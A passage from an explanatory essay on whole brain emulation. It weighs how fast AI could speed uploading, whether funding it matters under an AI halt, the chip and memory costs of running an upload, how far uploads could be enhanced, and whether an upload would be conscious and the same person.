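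Other projects with similar names have different aims. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which it will train on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. A model that learned to predict brain data could help doctors a great deal without reproducing the causes inside the brain, which an emulation must do.

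More money might bring uploading sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and djbinder puts annual spending in the low tens of millions of dollars. Spending hundreds of billions a year, as AI companies now do, would make a real difference, but few people expect that to happen.

Under all these forecasts, human brain uploading comes after human-level AI unless AI progress stops. djbinder thinks human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and Musk expects it within five. If they are right, the more useful question is how quickly AI could complete the work on uploading.

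### How much AI could speed it up

AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write simulations far faster than people can. It couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak through tissue much faster. djbinder therefore divides what would be left into three stages:

| Stage | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
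| Testing everything on mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt requires scanning another brain |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging is slow |

The stages mostly have to follow one another. Researchers would need a first version of the rules before testing a mouse emulation, and it would be reckless to cut up a person's brain before the mouse emulation worked. Together, the stages take between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months might be possible if some of the work overlapped, simulations replaced most experiments, nothing went wrong, and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment. More than twelve months is more realistic.

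These numbers are very uncertain. The memo describes its appendices, which contain many of the cost calculations, as rough estimates written mostly by the AI model Claude. At least one contains a clear mistake: it says that brain blocks one millimetre wide would swell to 16 centimetres, but a sixteenfold expansion would make them 1.6 centimetres wide. This exaggerates the volume of gel a thousandfold, but affects only the estimate of laboratory space, not the schedule.

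The supply of microscopes is a more serious problem. Scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 of them working for a year, or 64,000 working for three months. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. They would have to increase production more than a hundredfold while biologists were still working out the rules. djbinder thinks this is manageable, because the instruments are fairly simple and the components are the main constraint.

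It is also unclear when the estimated period begins. The estimate is for a scenario in which human-level AI arrives tomorrow, but it relies on superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle that isn't physical. If superintelligence came several years after human-level AI, and human-level AI could do only part of the work, uploading might take several years as well.

Schons doubts that AI would save as much time as people expect, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps and a delay in any of them can delay the rest. Suppose a research programme would take 24 years, a third of it spent growing, staining and imaging tissue. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, those eight years would remain. djbinder gets a much shorter time by assuming that somebody pays to do most of the physical work in parallel, which can shorten a scan but not the months a neuron takes to mature.

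Mistakes could add more delay. If a scan missed a protein that later turned out to matter, nobody could scan the brain again, because it would no longer exist. Long-term behaviour would be especially slow to check. To find out whether an emulated mouse aged and learned like a real one over a year, researchers would have to watch a real one for a year. A cautious team might also want to emulate monkeys successfully before trying a person.

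On the other hand, better simulations could greatly reduce the need to grow neurons, and improving software is one of the things AI does best. AI already helps with the research. For example, Claude wrote parts of the code for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*.

A superintelligence might also find a quicker way to scan. djbinder doubts it, because any method would have to extract petabytes of data from deep inside an object the size of a brain. Functional MRI works through the skull, but its finest detail is thousands of times too coarse. The best optical method for living brains is still about 70 times too coarse and reaches only a millimetre deep. X-rays can image dead tissue in fine detail without slicing it, but scanning a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years. These limits are good evidence about the methods people have thought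 of, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence might invent.

AI could improve a lot in twelve months, though that would be a short time in medicine. If its ability doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as able by the end. At the slower of the two TasteVal rates, it would be less than twice as able. The first upload would start with about the same ability as the person she came from, so her chances of catching up might depend more on how fast AI improved in the meantime than on whether uploading took six months or eighteen.

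### What a halt would change

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments halt AI research, so that machines stop improving while people work on making themselves more intelligent. How long the halt would have to last depends on when it starts.

If the halt began now, emulation researchers would have to work without advanced AI, and the halt would need to last more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic forecast. To have an even chance of lasting 22 years, it could have at most about a 3% risk of collapsing each year. If a human emulation took 50 years longer, that risk would have to stay below 1% a year for the same even chance. Uploading a particular person would take even longer.

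Embryo selection would take about as long as uploading and needs fewer breakthroughs, so genetic enhancement would be a serious alternative during an early halt, even though its effects would be much smaller.

A halt that began once AI had reached human level could be far shorter, because that AI could help with the research. It would also be harder to enforce, since many people would already have systems that could improve themselves. djbinder considers this kind of halt when asking whether emulation is worth funding now.

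Suppose uploads will be ready T months into the halt, and the halt collapses at a constant rate of h a month. The chance that it lasts T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Getting uploads ready Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those Δ months. When Δ is small, the chance of that is about:

hΔ × e^(−hT)

If the halt is very stable, uploads will arrive in time anyway. If it is very fragile, it will collapse long before they are ready. Saving time is most valuable in between, when h = 1/T and the halt lasts T months on average. The chance is then:

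Δ/(eT)

djbinder guesses that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring uploads forward by only about 0.3 months. If human-level AI is five years away, for example, everything the field learns before then might save one month, and $100 million would pay for about 30% of the work. Most of the rest would be wasted, because AI would soon do it better. With a 12-month build, 0.3 months is worth at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. If the halt would last ten years on average, the figure falls to about 0.2%, and if it would last two months, to less than 0.05%.

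The benefit shrinks further because the halt might never happen. The memo gives a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all and, if they would be, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a halt. It uses 0.3% as a typical value for the time saved, and assumes that having uploads before the halt collapsed would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these numbers implies that spending $100 million would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. All four numbers are guesses, and raising the chance that uploads would be useful to 50% would make the result five times as high.

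By the same formula, strengthening the halt looks much more worthwhile than hurrying the uploads. A halt that would last 12 months on average has a 37% chance of surviving a 12-month build. Halving the rate of collapse would raise that to 61%, a gain more than 20 times as large as the most that finishing the build 0.3 months sooner could provide. Faster research would have to cut the build to 6 months to achieve the same gain.

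The rules of a halt would also have to cover emulation research. djbinder estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, so a ban on large collections of them would make it hard to run even one. If governments made an exception for emulation, inspectors would have to check that nobody used those chips to train AI.

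## How far an upload could be enhanced, and whether it could match purpose-built AI

The gradual enhancement that Shulman expected in his comment on *We have to Upgrade* would take many steps. Some would need only a bigger computer, but others would need a theory of how the brain works that nobody has yet.

### From copying to redesign

The easiest way to enhance an upload is to make more copies of it, because a working emulation can be copied without anyone understanding why it works. A thousand copies of an engineer could check a thousand parts of a design at once. They would help much less with a problem that has to be solved one step at a time, and they probably couldn't follow an idea that the engineer herself can't.

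Running her faster does help with step-by-step problems, and again it takes a better computer rather than a better theory. At five times human speed, she could finish five years of thinking in one. The outside world wouldn't speed up, so a month-long laboratory experiment would feel to her like five months.

Engineers could also edit copies of an upload almost at random and keep the ones that improved. Salamon argues for this in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, because evolution also improved brains by trying variations. Engineers would need a good test of ability, but they wouldn't need to know why an edit worked. Shulman expects the gains to build up, because each round would start with the best copy from the last. If every round raised ability by 5%, it would double after about 14 rounds and reach ten times its starting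 level after about 47, though useful edits would probably get harder to find.

The test can miss dangerous side effects. An edit that improves her mathematics might also make her cruel, or cause a breakdown two years later. Shulman worries that competition could force uploads to accept such edits if rivals who risked insanity got more work done. An upload who edits herself could also be tempted to delude herself. In Sotala's example, someone ends her distress about her friends' deaths by making herself believe that they are still alive. Afterwards she may not want anyone to fix the delusion.

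Adding memory and tools requires more knowledge of the brain. She could use a computer through a virtual screen, but a direct connection might be faster. That connection would be easier to build than an implant, because engineers could read or change any emulated neuron without surgery and undo a mistake by restoring a saved copy. They would still have to find out how her brain stores knowledge, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise about implants. If the tool is an AI that reasons better than she does, she may add nothing to its answers.

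A skull wouldn't limit the size of an upload's brain, so engineers could also give her more neurons. Sotala cites evidence that bigger brains go with higher intelligence among rats, among people and across species. The link is loose, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Engineers would have to work out where to put the new neurons and what to connect them to, and she might need years to learn to use them, as a child does. Badly balanced connections could cause seizures. Doubling her neurons and synapses would also double the computer memory needed to run her.

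Redesigning the brain's circuits could bring the largest gains, but requires the most understanding. Sotala argues that a part specialised for one kind of problem can beat a general-purpose one because it exploits the regularities in that kind of problem. A part specialised for designing other parts could be especially valuable. He also mentions research on prostheses that replicate the functions of the hippocampus, which helps form memories, and the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

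But reproducing what a circuit does is easier than improving it. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place can break something elsewhere, and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder notes that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change.

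### What an hour of thought would cost

All of this depends on being able to afford the computers. djbinder's central estimate is that one upload would need about 20,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia launched in 2022, and that each would rent for $2 an hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

An hour of an upload's thought would cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour, so an upload would cost between 40 and 200 times as much. A year of life at human speed would cost about $350 million.

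Uploads compare even less well with AI. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. Future models may be larger, but even at 100 chips per copy, the chips could run 200. djbinder also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. An AI model would do it for a few cents, while an upload who needed three hours would cost between $24,000 and $120,000, roughly a million times as much.

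There would be very few uploads at first. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run 2,000 uploads, and 1% of the chips could run 20. Hanson's scenario might have a trillion uploads.

Experiments on edited copies would also be too expensive at these prices. Testing one copy for three months of her own time would take about 18 days at five times human speed and cost $17.5 million. A round with a thousand copies would cost $17.5 billion and occupy half the world's AI chips, and Shulman imagined using thousands or even millions of copies.

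### Why memory determines the number of chips

Most of the 20,000 chips are there to hold data. For each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, the computer has to store its strength, what it connects to, and the recent activity that affects how it will change. That takes about 20 bytes per synapse, or 3.5 petabytes in all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips is:

3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000

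djbinder reduces this by deleting the weakest synapses:

| Synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most of them | 1 petabyte | about 10,000 | $20,000 |

The chip counts are rounded, and 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 chips. A more serious problem is that nobody has tested such deletions on a detailed brain simulation. The weakest synapses may matter little to what someone says in the next minute, but they might hold faint memories or be about to grow stronger. If none of them can be deleted, the estimate doubles.

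The calculations can be done with fewer chips than the memory requires. A detailed simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps a second. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only about one to five times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9% of the steps. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip those steps. About 5,000 of the 20,000 chips could then do the calculations, and the rest would be needed only for their memory. A program that updated every synapse at every step would need between 400,000 and a million chips, mainly to move data in and out of memory fast enough.

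### Why speed is limited

In djbinder's design, all 20,000 chips have to finish one step before any starts the next, because a neuron on one chip may be about to receive a signal from a neuron on another. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds (millionths of a second) to calculate their activity for one step.

At human speed, a step lasts 100 microseconds, which leaves plenty of time. At five times human speed, it lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for updating synapses and passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, it lasts 10 microseconds, and the chips couldn't finish the neuron calculations, so djbinder expects uploads to run at no more than about five times human speed.

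With 40,000 chips, each would have half as many neurons to calculate and would need less than 6 microseconds to do it. But if the other 9 microseconds didn't shrink, Amdahl's law would again limit her speed, this time to about 11 times human speed, no matter how many chips were added.

This limit may be too strict. Signals between distant parts of a real brain often take a millisecond or more to arrive, so the chips that emulate those parts might need to exchange data only once every ten steps. Some brain simulators already save time this way. Adding chips could then raise the speed well beyond five times.

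Nobody has yet run a simulation of a human-sized brain at close to human speed. Fudan University's simplified simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain, so an upload at five times human speed would have to run about 600 times as fast as Fudan's.

### How reliable the inputs are

The neuron and synapse models in this estimate come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who call the combination "moderately complex". The combined model divides every neuron into five sections and tracks the electrical currents in each. The researchers warn that this is far from full biological realism, and that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of sections per neuron. The model also leaves out glia (the brain's other main type of cell), the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and long-term learning. djbinder adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles the data per synapse,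 but not the other missing mechanisms.

Emulating a person could therefore take much more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much detail an emulation needs. Nobody could afford the computing power at the upper end.

djbinder is more careful than Zanichelli and colleagues about how much of a computer's speed a brain simulation could use. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a human emulation with Colossus, a computer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That figure relies on special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI models use all the time but brain simulations can't. Without them, Colossus would manage about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, half of what the emulation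 needs if it updates every synapse at every step.

According to both sources, memory and the links between chips are larger obstacles than raw processing power. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which by djbinder's estimate is enough to hold all the data for an upload.

Memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004. In twenty years, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so memory doubled about every 2.2 years. If the cost of running an upload halved at that rate, the upload would be as cheap as a $200-an-hour worker after 12 to 17 years, but AI would also get cheaper in that time.

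### Whether the cost could fall a thousandfold

Matching a brain's abilities may take far fewer calculations than emulating the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. djbinder's emulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, or 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. If costs fell by the same factor, an hour of thought would cost between $8 and about $130, less than the skilled worker charges.

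But Carlsmith set memory aside. Eight H100s could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but they hold only 640 gigabytes. A brain's synapses would fit only if each byte represented about 270 of them. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have enough memory to store all the synapses in a brain simulation, so he had the computer regenerate the wiring at every step. This can work when a formula produces the wiring, but not for an upload, because her wiring holds her memories.

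Carlsmith also estimated only the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, assuming that somebody had written the right software. An AI could do those tasks without resembling any particular person. His estimate is therefore a reason to think that human-level minds can run on little computing power, but a much weaker reason to think that uploads can.

Neuromorphic chips might help with memory. They imitate the brain's layout by storing the data for each connection close to the circuits that use it, and they mostly work only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, an Intel system built for Sandia National Laboratories, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain would take 75 such systems for the neurons, but about 1,300 for the synapses.

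These chips work best with simple neurons. The more detailed neurons in djbinder's estimate change continuously, so updating them only when signals arrive saves little computation. Specialised hardware is also harder to change, so if researchers later found that an upload needed a missing mechanism, they might have to replace the chips as well as the software.

Simpler models of neurons would need fewer calculations. djbinder's five-section neuron takes about 3,450 operations per millisecond, while the simplest kind that fires, which Eon used for its virtual fly, takes between 4 and 40. This saving would become important if memory got much cheaper. Calculating the detailed neurons would still occupy 2,300 H100s, so an hour of thought on those chips couldn't cost less than about $4,600.

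The simplest neuron models, however, can't reproduce some patterns of firing, such as rapid bursts, or the separate processing in a real neuron's branches. Izhikevich's model can produce bursts and other patterns with not much more computing, but it also leaves out the branches. Nobody knows whether an upload made of such simplified neurons would think like the original. Simpler neurons also only slightly reduce the memory an upload needs, since almost all of its data describes synapses.

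### Distilling a brain into a neural network

A third way to reduce the computing power an upload needs is distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate another. AI companies use it to make small models that perform nearly as well as large ones. Engineers could also train a network to imitate an upload, and that network could use the fast multiplication circuits that brain simulations can't.

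How well this works may depend on whether the brain divides neatly into regions. If it does, engineers could replace one region at a time by recording every signal that enters and leaves it and training a small network to respond in the same way. A few minutes of activity might provide a huge amount of training data.

If the brain doesn't divide neatly into parts, they might have to learn from her behaviour alone, which carries much less information than her wiring. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second, a year of her behaviour, at 16 hours a day, comes to about 26 megabytes, while her wiring takes up about 2 petabytes. A network trained on so little data would be much like the language model trained on a diary.

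djbinder guesses that engineers could distil the next few seconds of someone's responses fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about how her memories and beliefs would change over months or years. To capture those changes, they might have to run the full emulation for years of her own time. One such year would cost about $70 million at five times human speed and take 73 days. It would also mean making a person live through years of experience to produce training data, which she might reasonably refuse to do.

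Distilling an upload could remove what made the person worth copying. An employer who only wants good legal advice will probably get it more cheaply from a purpose-built AI, so the reason to run an upload is to have a particular person, including the ways she might change her mind.

### Why Hanson expects much faster uploads

Hanson expects a typical upload to run about a thousand times faster than a living person, far above djbinder's limit of five times. Salamon considers speed-ups of a hundred or a thousand times if hardware is plentiful. She imagines a country that is four years ahead of its rivals when it creates the first uploads. At a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have four thousand subjective years to design safer AI, compared with twenty at five times.

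Much of the disagreement is about hardware. djbinder assumes 2022 chips and the kind of network that connects them now, while Hanson is writing about computers that may be a century away.

Physics seems to allow a thousandfold speed-up. Each step of the simulation would last a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 metres. If the chips had to exchange signals at every step, the computer would have to fit inside a building. That rules out a network spread over a large site, but not a compact, purpose-built machine. At a million times human speed, the top of Hanson's range, light would travel only 3 centimetres per step, less than the width of a brain. An upload that fast would need longer steps or much less frequent communication between its parts.

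The two also disagree about how cost depends on speed. For Hanson, running twice as fast costs about twice as much. On djbinder's figures, an upload's owner pays for the same memory at any speed up to the limit, so each hour of thought gets cheaper as the upload speeds up. Slowing down wouldn't save money by itself, so to save any, Hanson's slow-running retirees would have to take turns on the same chips, with their data in cheaper storage while they waited.

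### Whether an upload could replace the brain's slow parts

Even cheap uploads might not match AI, because they would inherit the brain's inefficiencies. Brains are made of living cells, which signal slowly and can learn only in ways that their chemistry allows, and much of the brain's activity has little to do with abstract thinking. djbinder therefore expects purpose-built AI to outclass uploads, since its developers can leave out whatever they don't need. Sotala made a similar point in 2012, citing estimates that start at 10¹⁸ operations a second for running an upload but go as low as 10¹¹ for other kinds of AI.

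djbinder also thinks the brain has more connections than it needs for the amount it learns. It has about 68,000 synapses for every second of an eighty-year life. But this may be a strength. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model trains on, and the extra connections may be part of the reason.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas 20,000 H100s use about 14 million watts. Most of that difference comes from making chips imitate cells, so better hardware could remove much of it without changing the upload's mind.

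People who expect uploads to catch up can accept that an upload would start at a disadvantage to purpose-built AI. Whenever AI developers found a better way to do what one of the upload's brain regions does, engineers could replace that region with the better version. After enough replacements, the upload would run on the same kind of software as the AI, without the brain's inefficiencies, though whether it would still be the same person is a separate question.

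The last replacements would speed her up the most. Suppose engineers replace the parts that do 90% of her thinking with parts that are a thousand times faster. By Amdahl's law, she becomes only about ten times faster, because she spends nearly all her time waiting for the remaining 10%. If they replace 99%, she becomes about 91 times faster. To match the AI's speed, she would have to give up nearly every part that came from her brain.

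Parts borrowed from AI would also have to work with the rest of the uploaded brain. A language model has no component that does the job of a particular person's hippocampus and exchanges signals with the neurons around it. Engineers would have to design one, which would require understanding how the rest of that person's brain uses those signals.

Replacing every part of an upload would take time, and AI may keep improving meanwhile. Suppose an upload needs 20 replacements, made one after another, and each takes six months to design and test. She would match AI after ten years if it had stopped improving when she started. But if its ability doubled every year, it would by then be about 1,000 times as able as when she started, and her first replacements would be badly out of date.

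However, AI could also help, as Shulman expects. Once engineers had worked out how to connect AI components to her mind, they could install each new advance soon after it appeared. If AI's ability doubles every M months and an advance takes L months to reach her, the AI stays ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/M)

If an upload stayed six months behind an AI, the AI would be about 1.4 times as able as her if its ability doubled every year, and four times as able if it doubled every three months. Either lead could matter in a competition, but the ratio would not grow. She could keep up this way only if the AI's owners shared their advances and nothing left over from her original brain slowed her down.

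djbinder is much more pessimistic about enhanced uploads, partly because the memo is about the first years after human-level AI. For uploads to become the first superintelligences in those years, everyone would have to stop improving AI that was already better than uploads and easier to improve. Shulman's prediction has no such deadline. They could both be right if uploads came too late to affect how superintelligence begins but caught up with it afterwards.

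A halt on AI would give uploads more time, but they might not use it to enhance themselves. Salamon points out that if living researchers can design human-level AI, uploaded ones can design it faster. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, suggests that a finished upload could make herself more intelligent and then protect people from AI. But work on enhancement, like work on emulation, could help AI developers first. Anyone who understands a brain circuit well enough to build a better one could put the improved version into an AI with no other human parts.

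## Whether an enhanced upload is still the person who was uploaded

Suppose a woman uploads her mind, replaces its parts one by one, and becomes as capable as the best machines. If the resulting mind is still her, a human has kept up. If she died in the scanner, a mind with her memories now rivals the machines, but she hasn't benefited. And if that mind no longer cares about anything she cared about, the people left behind gain little from its human origin.

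Someone who wants to escape death needs her upload to be conscious and to be the same person as her, but someone who mainly wants human concerns to shape the far future might accept a copy that shares those concerns, even if the original is dead.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. No instrument detects this, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either. He therefore doesn't count our ignorance about silicon against uploads. His main argument imagines replacing a brain gradually:

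1. Surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did.
2. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before and goes on saying that she is conscious.
3. By the end, her consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one replacement switched it off. The surgeons could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and each of those in smaller pieces still. Eventually either the change turns out to be gradual after all, or one neuron or part of a neuron makes the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems extremely unlikely.
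5. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only in black and white, say, but described colours correctly and sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience, which also seems implausible.
6. So her consciousness most likely stayed, and a complete upload would be conscious too.

Chalmers expects the doubts to disappear once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains. He may be right, but this change of opinion wouldn't be evidence that the friends and relatives were conscious, because they would behave the same way if they weren't.

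The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, rejects the first step because he thinks nobody could build a perfect silicon replacement for even one neuron. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so he thinks a replacement would need a metabolism too. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he gives another example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. If the devices can't do everything the neurons did, the patient's behaviour will change, and we lose our reason to think her consciousness stayed the same.

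These are serious obstacles to putting chips in a living brain, but they matter less for an upload. Software could calculate when a neuron would have fired to clear its waste, and could track simulated nitric oxide with some extra computing power. The replacements also may not have to be perfect. Real neurons are noisy, so if a device's errors were no larger than a neuron's own, the patient's behavior might vary no more than it already does from day to day.

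Seth's deeper objection is that a simulated brain may not be conscious. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation. He thinks consciousness more likely depends on being alive, but admits that he has no decisive argument for this and that most of his colleagues disagree.

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, by Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), is the best recent reply to the view that only living tissue can produce experience. It argues that if machines processed information exactly as brains do but weren't conscious, simply because they weren't alive, no experiment could show this. Researchers rely on what people say and do to find out what they experience, and a patient with a chip that did the same processing as the brain tissue it replaced would say and do the same things as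 before. Surgeons have put electrodes into a blind patient's visual cortex, and he reported seeing simple shapes or flashes when they switched the current on. Anyone who holds that only living tissue can produce experience would have to wonder whether he really saw them.

Alternatively, living brains might process information in ways that no machine can. Scientists could test that, but Klatzmann and Doerig say a test would have to show both that a feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Nobody has yet done both for any feature. For example, brains vary continuously while digital computers work in steps, so a computer can't follow a chaotic system exactly. Computers can't follow the weather exactly either, but they still get the size, speed and formation of hurricanes right.

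The post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points out that if frogs are conscious, supporters of this second view have to hold that no ordinary computer will ever match a frog's abilities.

Scientists have good reason to set aside a claim they can never test, but Klatzmann and Doerig accept that it could still be true. That possibility would worry someone deciding whether to let technicians slice up her brain.

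The choice of computer could also matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a view held by the researchers Milinkovic and Aru that consciousness may need the brain's style of computation, in which continuous and discrete processes work together and levels aren't cleanly separated. Hardware that isn't alive could in principle work that way. If Milinkovic and Aru are right, a person's upload might be conscious on a very different machine but not on today's AI chips.

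*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness partly by how much they would rule out. Some would count only against the theory that consciousness is computation, others would make a conscious digital machine unlikely, and only the strongest would make one impossible. The researchers disagree about which objections succeed.

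Even if Chalmers's replacement argument works, it applies only to an upload that works exactly as the original brain did, and enhancement changes how the brain works. If the woman swapped most of her circuits for parts designed for AI, she would behave differently at each step, and she could no longer use the argument to determine whether her consciousness had stayed. She would need a theory of which circuits matter for consciousness, which nobody has.

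### Whether the upload would be the same person

An identical twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experience as you, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin. So an upload can be conscious and exactly like the original without being the same person.

Chalmers gives one argument that uploading is death and another that it is survival. The pessimistic one starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Dave walks out of the laboratory as usual, and a computer starts running his upload. Call the man BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house, because BioDave is Dave. The argument then runs:

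1. If the scan leaves the original alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original lives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

An optimist could reject the second premise and say that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them. That is BioDave if he exists, and DigiDave if he doesn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to somebody else. If the scanner was supposed to destroy the brain and failed, DigiDave would be a different person with Dave's memories, even though he himself would be exactly the same as if it had worked.

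Rejecting the first premise is awkward too. If DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, they must be the same person, even when one is asleep and the other is at work. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to avoid this problem in a similar case, where surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies. He thought the original person survives as both without being identical to either, and that survival is what matters. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, though it doesn't settle whether DigiDave or BioDave would own Dave's house.

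The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), illustrates the case against surviving an upload with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, and he pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he hears the doctor tell him to come out of the scanner and realises that only the copy is free of the tumour. Schneider concludes that having the same mental pattern as someone isn't enough to be that person. She suggests that a person also has to follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out survival by uploading.

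Copying Jake didn't save the man in the scanner, as his horror shows. But the android isn't necessarily an impostor, because he also remembers climbing into the scanner, and from his perspective the treatment worked. If Parfit is right, the man had two futures ahead of him, and the chapter describes the bad one.

The optimistic argument replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Call him Dave₁ after one month, Dave₂ after two, and so on until he is entirely artificial at Dave₁₀₀:

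1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill a person. If the steps were smaller, they would have to say the same about replacing one neuron, yet people lose neurons all the time. A pessimist could say instead that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies a little each month. But the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, and Chalmers asks why that wouldn't gradually kill us too.

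If Dave survives the change over 100 months, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over a few hours or seconds. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace everything at once, which closely resembles destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that a person survives only by going through the intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

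Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to go through with it. He would be happy to upload gradually. Researchers are working on destructive scanning rather than gradual replacement, so the first people to upload may have to use the method he trusts least.

Other philosophers are just as divided. In the 2009 survey that asked about teletransportation, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Their answers depended heavily on what they thought a person is. Among those who thought a person continues through memories and other psychological links, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who thought a person is a living body or brain.

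### How much enhancement a person could survive

Schneider worries that enhancement could end a person even if uploading didn't. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, years later gets another to connect her to the internet, and then adds one enhancement after another. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

To become a superintelligent upload, a person has to survive both the move to a computer and a large enhancement. The views of personal identity that best support surviving the move leave the least room for large enhancements. If a person is a psychological pattern, she can move to a computer, but the pattern can't change too much. If she is a particular living brain, she can't move to a computer at all, though she might survive a great deal of enhancement as long as that brain stayed alive.

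Chalmers thinks she could survive even a complete change of mental design, if engineers changed one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Suppose each change preserves 99% of what is left of her original memories, habits and concerns. After 100 changes she keeps about 37% of them, and after 300 about 5%. Each loss would be no worse than forgetting a few old holidays, but the final mind would have little in common with her original one.

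Someone who cares only about an unbroken chain from the original person to the enhanced upload would say that she survived, while someone who cares about how much of her remains would say that she mostly didn't. They could agree on all the facts about her mind, so more research on brains may never settle which of them is right.

### Whether human-derived minds would keep human values

Chalmers expects minds based on human brains to have the same basic values as the original people, though their other values might shift with their circumstances. For instance, an upload that wants to stay alive may care more about the safety of uploads than that of living people. Uploads would also inherit our faults, but he thinks we at least understand those. On this view, a world run by enhanced uploads would be more familiar than one run by purpose-built AI, and perhaps safer.

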